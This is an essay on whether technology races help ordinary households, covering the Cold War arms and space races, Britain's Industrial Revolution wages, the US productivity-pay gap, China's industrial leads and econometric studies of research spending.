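The main benefit claimed for the arms race is that the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other. If nuclear weapons prevented a third world war, they may have been worth far more than $5.5 trillion. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, who called the period "the long peace", gave the weapons part of the credit. John Mueller, a political scientist, argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that memories of the Second World War and the superpowers' satisfaction with what they already held would have been enough to prevent war without them.

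Historians can't rerun the Cold War without the bomb to see who is right, and the length of the peace doesn't settle the question either. If wars between great powers broke out at random once every 40 years on average, about 14 percent of the gaps between them would last 80 years or more. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist who studies the statistics of war, calculated in 2018 that the peace would have to last at least another century to stand out clearly from the historical pattern.

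Any estimate also has to include the nuclear war that might have happened, for example during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there was a 30 percent chance of a war that would kill 50 million people, and that with them the chance fell to 3 percent but the war would kill 500 million. The expected number of deaths is 15 million either way. Slightly different guesses would make the weapons appear to raise or lower expected deaths by millions.

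Deterrence is also different from winning the race. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. If deterrence later kept the peace, it protected Americans, but also Soviet citizens and people in countries that never built a bomb.

Deterrence might also have worked with far fewer weapons. Schwartz notes that in 1957 the head of the US Navy thought 720 warheads on submarines would be enough to deter Moscow, when the United States already had almost six times as many warheads. American leaders feared they were behind in bombers and then in missiles, but they were ahead in both. The United States spent more than $400 billion on air defence, much of it after officials had learned that Soviet bombers posed no large-scale threat.

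Defenders of the larger arsenal can reply that no one knew how many weapons would survive a surprise attack, and that American protection persuaded allies such as West Germany not to build their own bombs. These are reasons to have a secure arsenal, and perhaps a large one, but they don't justify everything the United States bought.

### Apollo and its critics

President Kennedy cared more about beating the Soviet Union to the Moon than about exploring it. In November 1962 he told James Webb, the head of NASA, "I'm not that interested in space." Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration, estimates that Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $257 billion in 2020 dollars. That is roughly $4,300 for each of the country's 60 million or so households at the time, spread over 13 years.

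Most Americans didn't want to pay for the Apollo program. When Gallup asked in 1961 whether the country should spend an estimated $40 billion to send a man to the Moon, 58 percent said no and 33 percent said yes. The historian Roger Launius, who collected polls on the program, found that a majority thought Apollo was worth its cost only around the time of the first landing, when 53 percent did.

The day before Apollo 11 took off, the civil-rights leader Ralph Abernathy led poor families and two mule-drawn wagons to the launch site. He told Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, that a fifth of the nation lacked adequate food, clothing, shelter and medical care. Paine answered that if cancelling the launch could end poverty, he would cancel it. Whitney Young of the National Urban League objected that it would cost $35 billion to put two men on the Moon, when $10 billion would lift every poor American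 above the poverty line that year.

Young's comparison was a little unfair to NASA, because the $10 billion would have been needed every year. Apollo cost about $2 billion a year on average, which would have covered a fifth of that while the programme lasted, and Congress might not have spent the money on the poor. The official poverty rate fell from 22 percent in 1959 to 12 percent in 1969, so the race didn't stop progress against poverty. But Abernathy and Young were right that the people who gained most directly, such as engineers and aerospace firms, were seldom the people who needed help most.

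### Soviet victories and Soviet kitchens

For almost a decade, the Soviet Union had the more impressive record in space. It launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, hit the Moon with a probe in 1959, sent the first man into orbit in 1961 and the first woman in 1963, and carried out the first spacewalk in 1965.

Soviet households gained little from the nuclear and space races. In 1960, the year before Yuri Gagarin's flight, they had 4 refrigerators and 8 television sets for every 100 families, according to official statistics, while nearly every American home had both. In June 1962 the government raised the price of meat by about 30 percent and butter by about 25 percent. Workers in Novocherkassk went on strike, and soldiers shot and killed more than 20 people.

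Soviet military spending was secret, and outsiders disagreed about its size. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate from 6–8 percent of national output to 11–13 percent, compared with about 5 percent in the United States. In a study for Congress, Gertrude Schroeder and Imogene Edwards estimated that the average Soviet citizen consumed about a third as much as the average American that year.

The arms race explains only a small part of that gap. If military spending was 12 percent of output and household consumption was 55 percent, halving military spending and giving households the savings would have raised their consumption by 11 percent, from about 34 to 38 percent of the American level. The effect could have been larger, since the armed forces also took many of the best engineers and materials. But central planning would have kept Soviet shops poorly stocked even without the arms race.

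Success in space had little to do with comfort at home in the Soviet Union, where life improved after the country lost the race to the Moon. The giant rocket built for its Moon landing failed in all four test flights between 1969 and 1972, and the government kept the project secret for years. By 1980 there were 86 refrigerators for every 100 Soviet families.

### Benefits that nobody planned

Supporters of both races often point to useful inventions that came out of them. A case history can trace an invention to a military budget, but it can't show what the same engineers would have made with the same money without a race. People also remember the successes, and few lists of spin-offs mention the nuclear-powered bomber, which cost more than $7 billion and never produced a workable design. Two races between the same two countries are also too few to show what races usually do.

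**Science education.** Bills for federal aid to schools had repeatedly failed in Congress, partly because of disputes over segregation and church schools. Sputnik helped break the deadlock, and in September 1958 Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans, fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Americans probably got this money sooner because the Soviet Union had launched a satellite first.

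Reform of the science curriculum had begun before Sputnik. The historian John Rudolph told Astronomy magazine that its purpose was to help the public understand research, not necessarily to train more scientists. The National Defense Education Act's loans and fellowships mainly helped Americans. Britain, which had no Moon program, also expanded its universities in the 1960s.

**Satellite navigation.** In October 1957 two physicists at Johns Hopkins University, William Guier and George Weiffenbach, worked out Sputnik's orbit from the changing pitch of its radio signal. A colleague realised that a ship could reverse the method and find its own position from a satellite's known orbit. The US Navy built the first such system, Transit, to guide submarines carrying nuclear missiles, and opened it to civilians in 1967. The armed forces began work on Transit's successor, GPS, in 1973.

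Without the arms race, probably no one would have paid for Transit so early. The European Union later built a civilian system, Galileo, but by then GPS had shown how useful satellite navigation was. American taxpayers paid for GPS, and anyone with a receiver can use it free, including taxi drivers in Moscow and in countries that have never launched a rocket.

**Computer networking.** Eisenhower's government set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency in 1958 in response to Sputnik. In 1969 the agency connected the first computers of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, mainly so that researchers could share expensive machines. Its key technique, packet switching, breaks messages into small pieces that travel separately. Paul Baran at RAND devised it to help military communications survive a nuclear attack, but Donald Davies in Britain invented it independently for civilian computing.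 So the idea didn't depend on the Cold War, although the American money for a large network probably did.

Rivalry with the United States was not enough to give the Soviet Union a national computer network. The Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed one in 1962, but competing ministries blocked it, as Benjamin Peters recounts in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016). When Russians came online in the 1990s, they used technical standards whose development American taxpayers had funded, and the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee had invented at CERN, a European physics laboratory that does no military research.

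## Countries that led in industry: Britain, the United States, Japan and China

The nuclear and space races affected households mainly through taxes. A lead in industry affects them more directly, because the leading firms hire workers and sell things people buy. Britain led in cotton, iron and steam power from the late eighteenth century, and the United States led in most advanced industries after 1945. Japanese firms overtook American ones in several fields in the 1980s, and Chinese firms now dominate the production of solar panels, batteries and electric cars.

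### Sixty years of slow wages in Britain

During the Industrial Revolution, British workers produced much more, but their pay rose slowly. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) estimates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, meaning wages adjusted for prices, rose by 12 percent. Allen named this period after Friedrich Engels, who published a famous account of the English working class in 1845. The worst years were from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63 percent a year and real wages didn't grow at all. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

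According to Allen's figures, the gains went to the owners of capital. Profits rose from about 20 percent of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than 40 percent by the middle of the nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60 percent to about 50 percent.

Allen explains both the pause and its end by the supply of capital. If each weaver needs one loom, a town with 100 looms has no use for a 101st weaver, so weavers can't push up their pay, however productive the looms are. Once the town has 110 looms and 100 weavers, the mill owners have to compete for workers. Britain after 1800 was like the first town. New inventions and a growing urban population created a need for machines, houses and roads, and the return on capital rose from about 10 percent a year to more than 20 percent. Workers on average saved nothing, but capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits.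 As profits grew, investment rose from 6 percent of output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s, and by about 1850 there was enough capital for higher productivity to raise wages.

When Allen removed population growth from his model, the pause disappeared, because savers no longer had to equip so many new workers. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth can't fully explain the pause.

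The model reproduces the timing well. However, Allen calibrated it with labour's share of income in 1770 and 1860, so it was bound to show that share falling between those years. Other historians doubt that the share fell.

### Disputes over the wage data

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, reworked the comparison with newer data and found that, by Allen's method, output per worker rose 39 percent, not 46. The 12 percent figure for wages comes from a series by Charles Feinstein, and it becomes 18 percent with Allen's price index. Another historian, Gregory Clark, puts the increase in wages much higher.

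Most surviving records give pay by the day, so historians have usually estimated annual incomes by multiplying daily pay by an assumed 250 working days. In *Unreal wages*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2018) instead collected 6,800 payments to people hired by the year, and concluded that earlier estimates understate incomes during the Industrial Revolution.

| Change in Britain, 1780–1840 | Rise |
|---|---|
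| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts's correction | 39% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real incomes, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

The higher incomes may partly reflect more days of work. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that the working year had grown to well over 300 days by the Industrial Revolution. If daily pay stays the same and the working year lengthens from 250 days to 330, annual income rises by 32 percent, but the worker has 80 fewer days off.

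Crafts also argues that profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners' rents, rather than wages. British manufactured goods became cheaper relative to the things workers bought, so the cost of labour to employers, measured against the price of British output, rose faster than workers' living standards. Using output prices, he found that labour's share of income rose slightly, from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860. Even so, over the first 50 years of the Industrial Revolution, from 1770 to 1820, workers' purchasing power rose by only about 12 percent.

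Without the new technology, British workers would probably have become poorer instead of making that small gain, even if it took decades to make them much richer. Britain's population was growing by more than 1 percent a year, and Crafts estimates that in earlier times such growth would have cut real wages by about 25 percent.

Foreign customers benefited from cheap British cloth without having to work in the mills, although many Indian weavers lost their livelihoods to it. Cotton goods grew from 6 percent of British exports in the mid-1780s to 42 percent in 1814–16. As cotton goods became cheaper, the quantity of imports Britain could buy with a given quantity of exports fell by 44 percent between 1801 and 1840.

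### Weavers, votes and unions

Averages don't show what happened to particular trades. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how handloom weavers, who worked at home, at first gained from mechanisation. Spinning machines produced so much cheap yarn that weavers were in great demand from about 1780 to 1800. Their weekly pay then fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820. A parliamentary committee calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income could buy. The average across the four foods fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds by 1818–25.

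The power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson blame, can't have done all the damage to handloom weavers. In 1820 Britain had about 14,000 power looms and 240,000 handloom weavers, and the first power looms were hardly faster than handlooms. Handloom weaving was also easy to learn and cheap to start, so it attracted more people than it could support. The power loom did far more harm after 1820, when it became many times faster.

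In their view, workers need both useful technology and political power to gain from growth. Before 1832, fewer than 10 percent of British men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. After about 1850, railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work, such as repair, design and clerical jobs. Over the same period, more men got the vote and unions could negotiate over pay.

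The timing suggests Allen is right about how the pause ended. Real wages grew by 0.86 percent a year between 1830 and 1860, before Parliament gave many urban workers the vote in 1867 and secured the legal position of unions in 1871. Politics may have mattered more from 1860 to 1900, when wages grew by 1.61 percent a year and outpaced output. Cheap American grain and emigration also helped in those years, though Allen thinks they were secondary.

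### Shared growth in the United States, and its end

American families shared widely in growth after the Second World War. Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute calculated in 2015 that productivity rose by 97 percent between 1948 and 1973, and the hourly pay of typical workers, including benefits, by 91 percent. Real family income roughly doubled for rich and poor alike. The United States had the world's leading firms in aircraft, computers and many other fields, so this period is the best example for people who believe that a national lead enriches ordinary citizens.

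But incomes rose even faster in countries that were behind. According to the economic historian Angus Maddison, output per head grew by about 2.5 percent a year in the United States between 1950 and 1973, by 4 percent in France, 5 percent in West Germany and 8 percent in Japan. The other three countries were rebuilding after the war and could adopt methods Americans had already developed. The American lead may have raised pay at home somewhat, as Samuelson thought when he wrote about the country's near-monopoly on know-how, but other countries achieved shared growth without it.

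The United States remained a technological leader after 1973, but typical pay fell behind productivity. Bivens and Mishel found that productivity rose by 72 percent between 1973 and 2014, while typical hourly pay rose by only 9 percent. *Conversable Economist*'s *Is the US Economy Having an Engels' Pause* (2019) explicitly compares the American experience with Britain's. Humphries and Weisdorf note that the fall in labour's share of American income since the 1980s, from 65 to 60 percent, is small by historical standards and might prove temporary. Even a temporary fall could last a long time, since the British pause lasted longer than most working lives.

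Economists disagree about how large the American gap is, partly because they adjust for prices in different ways. If hourly pay doubles while consumer prices rise by 80 percent and the prices of what businesses produce rise by 60 percent, real pay rises by 11 percent on the first measure and 25 percent on the second. The two price measures can differ because businesses also produce machines and computers, whose prices have risen less than rents and medical bills.

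The economist Martin Feldstein argued in 2008 that average pay had kept up with productivity if one counted benefits and adjusted pay for inflation using the prices of business output. That is a good test of whether employers pay workers for what they produce. The consumer prices and median pay that Bivens and Mishel used are more relevant to household welfare. Bivens and Mishel attributed more than two-thirds of the gap between productivity and median pay since 1973 to rising inequality, and most of the rest to the difference between consumer and output prices.

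Despite the gap, productivity growth probably still pushed up typical pay, while other forces held it down. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers found that from 1973 to 2016, when productivity growth was one percentage point faster, median pay growth was 0.7 to 1 percentage points faster. Economists have blamed the gap on automation, imports and weaker unions, among other things. About a third of American employees belonged to a union in the mid-1950s, compared with about a tenth now.

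### Ding's case for spreading technology

Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that nations rise by quickly spreading general-purpose technologies, rather than by dominating the newest industries. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving and have uses in most parts of the economy. Spreading them quickly depends above all on training large numbers of ordinary engineers and technicians.

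*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews Ding's evidence and includes his reply. In Ding's account, Britain became the leading economy because it spread mechanisation across many trades, not because of cotton alone. Mechanics' institutes held evening lectures for working people, and associations brought engineers together with scientists and entrepreneurs.

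Ding's second case is the contest that began in the late nineteenth century. German chemists made many of the period's great discoveries, but Americans spread machine tools, interchangeable parts and basic chemical processes through a much wider range of industries. Maddison's estimates put American output per head in 1913 about 45 percent above Germany's. Germany lost the productivity race, but its workers had public insurance for health, accidents and old age by 1889, while the United States did not create national old-age pensions until 1935.

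Japan led in important industries but did not overtake the United States. Its firms excelled in consumer electronics and made about half of the world's computer chips by value in 1988. American businesses, especially in services, used computers more widely, and American productivity surged in the 1990s. Ding also compared software-engineering education and the spread of computers across a larger group of countries, so his argument depends less on a few famous cases.

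David Kang, one of the reviewers, objects that Japan had too few people to match the American economy. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's output per head reached about 85 percent of the American level and its total output 71 percent. These two figures can't be based on the same prices. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so at 85 percent of American output per head, its total output would have been only about 43 percent as large. The 71 percent figure reflects the strong yen of the time. Kang is right that Japan had little chance of becoming the larger economy, but it could still have become the more productive one, which is closer to what Ding wants to explain.

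The collapse of share and property prices in the early 1990s and the banking crisis that followed also held Japan back. Kang reports that the economy grew by only about 1 percent a year from 1990 to 2019. Much of the difference in growth between Japan and the United States came from ageing, though. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Gustavo Ventura and Wen Yao found that output per working-age adult grew slightly more in Japan than in the United States between 1998 and 2019, so Japan did much less badly on this measure than the story of a lost race suggests. But average real wages in Japan hardly rose, partly because many of the women and older people who took jobs worked part time.

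The more serious objection to Ding's theory concerns how he identifies good institutions. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out that calling training effective wherever technology spread doesn't show which kinds of training work. Daniel Drezner adds that people may take decades to recognise a general-purpose technology, and that Ding's book contains little about political conflict. Ding accepts that he did not specify exactly what makes training effective, but answers that researchers can use patents to identify early which technologies have many uses, and that governments can at least avoid mistakes such as turning away foreign students who would become engineers.

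Ding's claims are also limited to national power. In a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a trade policy think tank in Brussels, he said his book is about how new technology could have made Britain more productive than its rivals, if technology drove Britain's rise. He said it was not meant to explain that rise completely.

Households are more likely to gain when a technology spreads widely than when their country dominates one industry. Ding observes that policies for spreading technology benefit people across the economy, while support for a single industry benefits a narrower group. Crafts dates Britain's steam age to after 1830, about when wages began to rise. Diffusion makes a country more productive, but it doesn't determine how people divide the gains. American firms spread computers widely, yet typical pay still lagged far behind productivity.

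Kang thinks China is more likely than Japan to catch up with the United States, because it has four times as many people as the United States and so needs only a quarter of the output per person to have an economy as large. China could therefore win the contest for size while its people still produced far less, on average, than Americans.

### China's leads and China's households

China dominates particular industries more than Japan did. It has more than 80 percent of the world's capacity at every main stage of making solar panels, according to the International Energy Agency. In 2024 it also made more than three-quarters of all lithium-ion batteries and over 70 percent of the world's electric cars.

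Chinese households receive an unusually small part of what the country produces. Household consumption was about 40 percent of Chinese output in 2024, compared with about 68 percent in the United States and somewhat more than half worldwide. Wages and welfare payments make up a small share of China's national income, and many families save heavily because pensions and health insurance are limited.

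Living standards can rise fast even when household consumption is a low share of the economy. China's economy has grown so much since 2000 that household consumption has increased roughly fivefold in real terms. The share was even lower in 2010, at about 35 percent, before China had its present lead in electric cars and batteries. So that lead did not cause the low share, but it hasn't raised it much either.

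Households help pay for industrial leads. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2025 that China's support for favoured industries, through subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land, cost about 4 percent of output a year. If the government gave that money to households and they spent all of it, consumption would rise by about a tenth.

Leadership has not always made Chinese firms profitable. They built enough solar factories to make about twice as many panels as the world was installing, and prices fell by almost half in 2023. Many solar investors lost money. Longi, one of the largest manufacturers, lost 8.6 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in 2024. Reuters found from company filings that five leading solar firms cut 87,000 jobs that year, nearly a third of their combined workforce. Shareholders did gain from the lead in batteries at CATL, the largest battery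 maker, which earned about 51 billion yuan in 2024.

Buyers have gained most reliably. In May 2025 the carmaker BYD cut the price of its cheapest electric model in China to 55,800 yuan, less than $8,000. Almost half of new cars sold in the country in 2024 were electric or plug-in hybrids. Foreigners have benefited too. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, according to the energy research group Ember, as families and businesses tried to escape expensive and unreliable grid power. This fits Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only a small share of the value they create. Americans benefit less because their government put a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars in 2024.

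Chinese leaders have decided that prices have fallen too far. They call the problem *neijuan*, or "involution", meaning competition so intense that everyone works harder and nobody gets ahead. In July 2025 Xi Jinping chaired a meeting that called for ending disorderly price-cutting and closing outdated factories. A revised competition law that took effect that October barred online platforms from forcing sellers to charge less than cost. In January 2026 the government announced that it would stop refunding value-added tax on exported solar panels from April and phase out the refund on batteries by 2027.

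Ending the refunds lets the Chinese treasury keep money that had helped foreigners buy cheap panels. Higher prices would help the surviving manufacturers and make their workers' jobs safer, but Chinese buyers would pay more and workers at closed factories would lose their jobs. Officials also have to keep this campaign from creating a cartel. In January 2026 the market regulator warned makers of polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, not to agree among themselves on prices or output.

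None of these measures directly gives households a larger share of national income. A separate policy does so on a small scale by paying parents 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each child under three.

### Institutions and the choice of cases

Workers' ability to bargain seems to distinguish the periods of shared growth from the others. Unions were strong in America in the 1950s and gained ground in Britain after 1870. British workers in 1810 could not legally join together to demand higher pay, and workers in China today may join only unions within a federation that the Communist Party controls. Public spending also matters. China's household registration system makes it harder for many rural migrants to use schools and health insurance in the cities where they work, so they have more reason to save and less to spend.

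Scarce labour can also raise wages without strong unions. British wages began to rise once there was enough capital to employ the growing population, and American pay grew faster in the tight labour market of the late 1990s. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the rise in wages came from unions and governments and how much from employers' need for workers.

Comparing only famous leaders can also mislead. Countries that became rich and powerful had engineers, schools and inventive firms, but so did some countries that never led. Switzerland has been one of the richest countries for decades without being a great power or winning a race for a general-purpose technology. Testing whether leadership itself helps would require comparing leaders with similar countries that came second, including those that spent heavily and failed.

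Comparisons within one country partly avoid this problem. The United States was a technological leader before and after 1973, yet typical pay kept up with productivity only in the earlier period. Britain was still the leading industrial economy when its wages began to catch up. Many other things changed in both countries, so these comparisons can't show which institution made the difference.

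## Natural experiments: what race-driven research spending did for the economy

Economists can separate cause from effect more convincingly when factors outside the economy determine who receives research money. The Second World War and the Cold War provided several such cases.

### Why rivalry helps to separate cause from effect

Governments usually pay for research where it looks promising, which makes it hard to tell how much growth the spending caused. Suppose an agency gives contracts to computer makers in a fast-growing city, and the companies double in size over ten years. They might have doubled without the contracts. A similar problem arises with whole countries, since a government may raise research budgets to fight a recession or cut them to fight inflation, and recessions and inflation affect growth too.

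Sputnik is useful to economists because nothing in the American economy caused it. The launch led Congress to create NASA in 1958, and money then went to companies that already had relevant skills. If those companies later grew faster than similar ones, the money is a likely reason.

Even when rivalry drove the spending, the space programme's effects are hard to isolate, because fear of the Soviet Union also brought more missiles and more aid to universities. The comparisons also don't measure the value of winning, since NASA would have paid the same contractors if Soviet cosmonauts had reached the Moon a week before Apollo 11.

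### Counties that already knew about rockets

Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, estimated the effect of NASA's contracts on American manufacturing. They couldn't just compare firms with and without contracts, because NASA had looked for the most promising technology it could find. To get a list of space technologies that didn't depend on NASA's choices, they used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet programme. They then searched American patents from before 1958 for those technologies to identify which industries in which counties had space expertise before the race began.

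The invented growth rates below show how the comparison works.

| Growth over ten years | County with early space patents | County without them |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of rocket parts | 60% | 20% |
| Makers of furniture | 15% | 10% |

Rocket-part makers grew 40 points faster in the first county. But furniture makers also grew 5 points faster there, so it was a slightly better place for any business. Subtracting the 5 leaves 35 points as the estimated effect of the space race.

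The real data cover large urban counties from 1947 to 1992. Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot* (2023), an earlier draft, reports that industries with and without space expertise grew at about the same rate before the race, which makes it more plausible that they would have continued to do so if the race hadn't happened. The results also held when Kantor and Whalley accounted for military contracts and differences in workers' skills.

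In the American Economic Association's interview *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said that industries with early space expertise grew 35 to 50 percent more than others in employment, output and capital. He and Whalley detected no gains in other industries in the same county or in neighbouring counties.

The favoured firms became bigger but hardly more productive. Economists usually measure productivity as output per combined unit of labour and capital, which they call total factor productivity. If a factory hires 40 percent more workers, buys 40 percent more machines and makes 40 percent more parts, its total factor productivity hasn't changed.

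Whalley also estimated the fiscal multiplier, the extra output from each extra dollar of government spending. His estimate was about 0.3, so a dollar spent on the space race added 30 cents of output. The estimate in the 2023 draft was 1.6, close to what other economists had found for ordinary government spending. Such a large revision is a reason not to rely heavily on either number. In both the draft and the later interview, however, there was no sign that NASA's contracts raised productivity in the places that received them.

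The effects were not much larger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s, even though new technologies can take decades to produce economic gains. Kantor's explanation is that engineers reached the Moon by combining existing ideas. The workforce fits this explanation, since private contractors employed about 90 percent of the people working on NASA's programmes in 1965 and universities employed 1.7 percent, according to the Kantor and Whalley draft.

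These results don't make the Moon landing a failure. Whalley thinks people should judge such a programme by how much they value completing the mission, and Kantor's university quotes him as saying that the geopolitical benefits were real (Florida State University, 2026). But the results would have disappointed a voter who supported Apollo because they expected it to make American industry more productive.

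### Seven decades of research budgets

Other economists have studied whether research affects the whole country's productivity. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023, revised December 2025) collected the research budgets of NASA, the Defense and Energy departments, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation from 1947 to 2019. They found 257 large changes and used budget documents, congressional reports and newspapers to work out the reason for each. They set aside 46 that were responses to recessions, inflation or energy shocks. Most of the rest had long-term aims, such as landing on the Moon or curing cancer.

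They then followed productivity for 15 years after each change. They dated each change to when Congress provided the money, because companies might react before an agency spent it. They also allowed for earlier trends in productivity, research and share prices, in case Congress was responding to a promising technology that would have raised productivity anyway.

Civilian research had no clear effect for several years. But after 8 to 15 years, productivity was about 0.2 percent higher for each 1 percent increase in the government's stock of research, meaning the value of all its past research minus what has become obsolete. Other signs of innovation appeared earlier or at about the same time. For example, the number of new doctorates in science and engineering was more than 1 percent higher after about ten years.

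Some of the productivity increase came from schools, roads and power systems, which state and local governments built more of after civilian research budgets rose. After removing the estimated effect of this infrastructure, Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate that a 1 percent larger research stock raises output by about 0.11 percent. The stock is worth about 6 percent of a year's national output, so enlarging it by 1 percent costs 0.06 percent of output. A yearly gain of 0.11 percent on an outlay of 0.06 percent is a return of roughly 180 percent a year. Their estimates of the return range from 140 to 210 percent, compared with about 12 percent for public infrastructure.

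Research becomes outdated quickly, so the government has to keep replacing it. Suppose the government adds $1 to its stock of research and spends 16 cents a year to maintain that addition forever. If future dollars lose 7 percent of their value for each year of waiting, the total cost is worth $3.29 today. At an annual return of 171 percent, the extra output is worth $24.43 today, or $7.43 for each dollar spent. The $7.43 figure isn't directly comparable with the multiplier of 0.3, which covers only manufacturing output in particular places.

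Returns this high deserve some suspicion. Much of the evidence comes from the late 1950s and early 1960s, and the results are only marginally significant without those years. The estimates are also averages for the whole postwar period, and returns on today's research may be lower.

If the historical estimates still hold, they strengthen the case for some race-driven spending now. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which Congress passed partly to compete with China, authorised more money for civilian science as well as subsidies for chip factories. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, project that the law's research provisions would add over $40 billion to output in their best year, more than their total cost over a decade. The projection relies on the historical estimates, so it can't confirm them.

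### One space race and two answers

NASA received most of the extra money in the civilian budget increases that Fieldhouse and Mertens studied. When they used only changes in NASA's budget, productivity still rose by about 0.2 percent, although the rise took longer. But NASA's contracts barely raised productivity in the counties and industries that received them.

Part of the explanation may be that comparisons between places miss any benefit that reaches all of them. Suppose NASA's demand for reliable computer chips makes chips better and cheaper, and every factory in the country becomes 1 percent more productive. A county full of space contractors gains 1 percent, and so does a county with none, so an economist who only compares the two will conclude that NASA had no effect.

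To address this problem, Kantor and Whalley used a model of trade and migration to look for effects outside the favoured counties, and found them too small to change the national result. But a benefit shared equally by every county would be hard to detect this way too. Their data also leave out services, universities, NASA's own laboratories and foreign countries. They do not count benefits such as the hay a farmer saves because of a weather satellite's forecast.

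National figures can include all these benefits, but they make it hard to separate NASA's effect from that of other things that changed at the same time. NASA's budget grew in the 1960s along with medical research, universities and the interstate highways. Research and public works then grew more slowly, and so did productivity. Fieldhouse and Mertens try to isolate NASA's effect by allowing for the budgets of other civilian agencies. They also subtract the effect of public works, but they assume that a given increase in roads and other works always raises productivity by the same percentage. They acknowledge that if the first interstate highways raised productivity more than later public works did, their method attributes some of the highways' effect to research.

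Both findings could be correct if NASA's contractors produced knowledge that helped the whole economy without becoming more productive themselves. But only the national figures support this explanation, and they can't fully separate the Moon programme from everything else that happened in the 1960s. The evidence that civilian research in general raises productivity is better. Fieldhouse and Mertens still found a rise of about 0.2 percent when they left NASA out, although the estimate was less certain.

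That result also suggests that research can be productive without a rival, since nobody was racing the NIH to understand heart disease. A rival may still help persuade Congress to fund it, as it did after Sputnik.

### Basic research, development and defence

The kind of research a government funds may matter more than its reason for funding it. Basic research seeks knowledge without a particular use in mind, such as why metals crack. Development turns existing knowledge into a product, such as a nozzle for one model of rocket. Many more industries can use a discovery about metals than can use the nozzle.

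A race against a deadline favours development, because the quickest way to win is to improve what already works. When civilian research budgets rose, up to 32 cents of each extra dollar went to basic research, according to Fieldhouse and Mertens, and that funding lasted after the rest had fallen. When defence research budgets rose, up to 66 cents of each extra dollar went to development.

They detected no lasting increase in productivity from defence research, but their estimates are too imprecise to show whether the effect is positive, negative or zero. Besides the emphasis on development, they point to secrecy. The armed forces classify much of what they learn to keep it from enemies, which also keeps American companies from using it. Military inventions may also take more than 15 years to reach civilian industry, as the internet did.

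Three other studies give a more favourable view of military funding. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) asked whether public research replaces or encourages private research. They used data on industries in many rich countries and on individual firms in France. To avoid confusing cause and effect, they predicted how much money each industry would receive from changes in defence research spending. If aerospace usually gets 40 percent of a country's defence research money and chemicals 2 percent, a $1 billion increase should bring aerospace about $400 million and chemicals about $20 million, regardless of which industry is doing better at the time.

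"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10 percent increase in public research money led companies in the same industry to spend 5 to 6 percent more on their own research. In an industry where the government spends $100 million on research and companies spend $200 million, an extra $10 million from the government would lead the companies to spend another $10 million to $12 million. The additional private research also raised productivity.

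This partly agrees with the American results. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that each extra dollar of defence research had added about 85 cents to the stock of private research after five years, but that the private stock later fell below where it would otherwise have been. A study that covers only the first few years after a military build-up may therefore show a benefit that doesn't last.

*America, Jump-Started* (2023), by Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, examines the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which gave contracts to universities and companies during the Second World War for work on radar, penicillin and much else. According to Fieldhouse and Mertens, the paper shows that this research helped centres of technology grow after the war and encouraged innovation for a long time. The results differ from those for NASA, although both programmes were urgent and relied on outside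 contractors. One plausible reason is that wartime scientists opened new fields, especially in electronics, while Apollo's engineers mostly applied existing knowledge. But a local centre can also grow by attracting inventors from elsewhere, so its growth can overstate the gain to the country.

In *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending* (2025), Juan Antolin-Diaz and Paolo Surico found that increases in total military spending raised output and productivity in the long run. They attribute this to research, which takes a larger share of government spending during a military build-up. On this account, spending more on soldiers' pay or ammunition would not have the same effect. Their evidence includes the world wars, which Fieldhouse and Mertens's budget data do not cover. Fieldhouse and Mertens think that wartime research may help to explain why productivity grew so fast in the 1950s.

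Together, these studies provide good evidence that civilian research raises productivity and mixed evidence that military research does. They don't support the claim that all race-driven spending pays for itself.

### From productivity to pay

None of these studies shows what happened to the income of a typical household. Kantor and Whalley come closest, because their data include the total labour income of manufacturing workers in each county and industry. But total pay can rise because a company hires more people, without paying each worker more. Employment and output in the space industries grew by similar amounts, so most of the gain probably came as extra jobs, which helped people who would otherwise have earned less. Inventors also moved to the favoured places, so some of the benefit went to newcomers.

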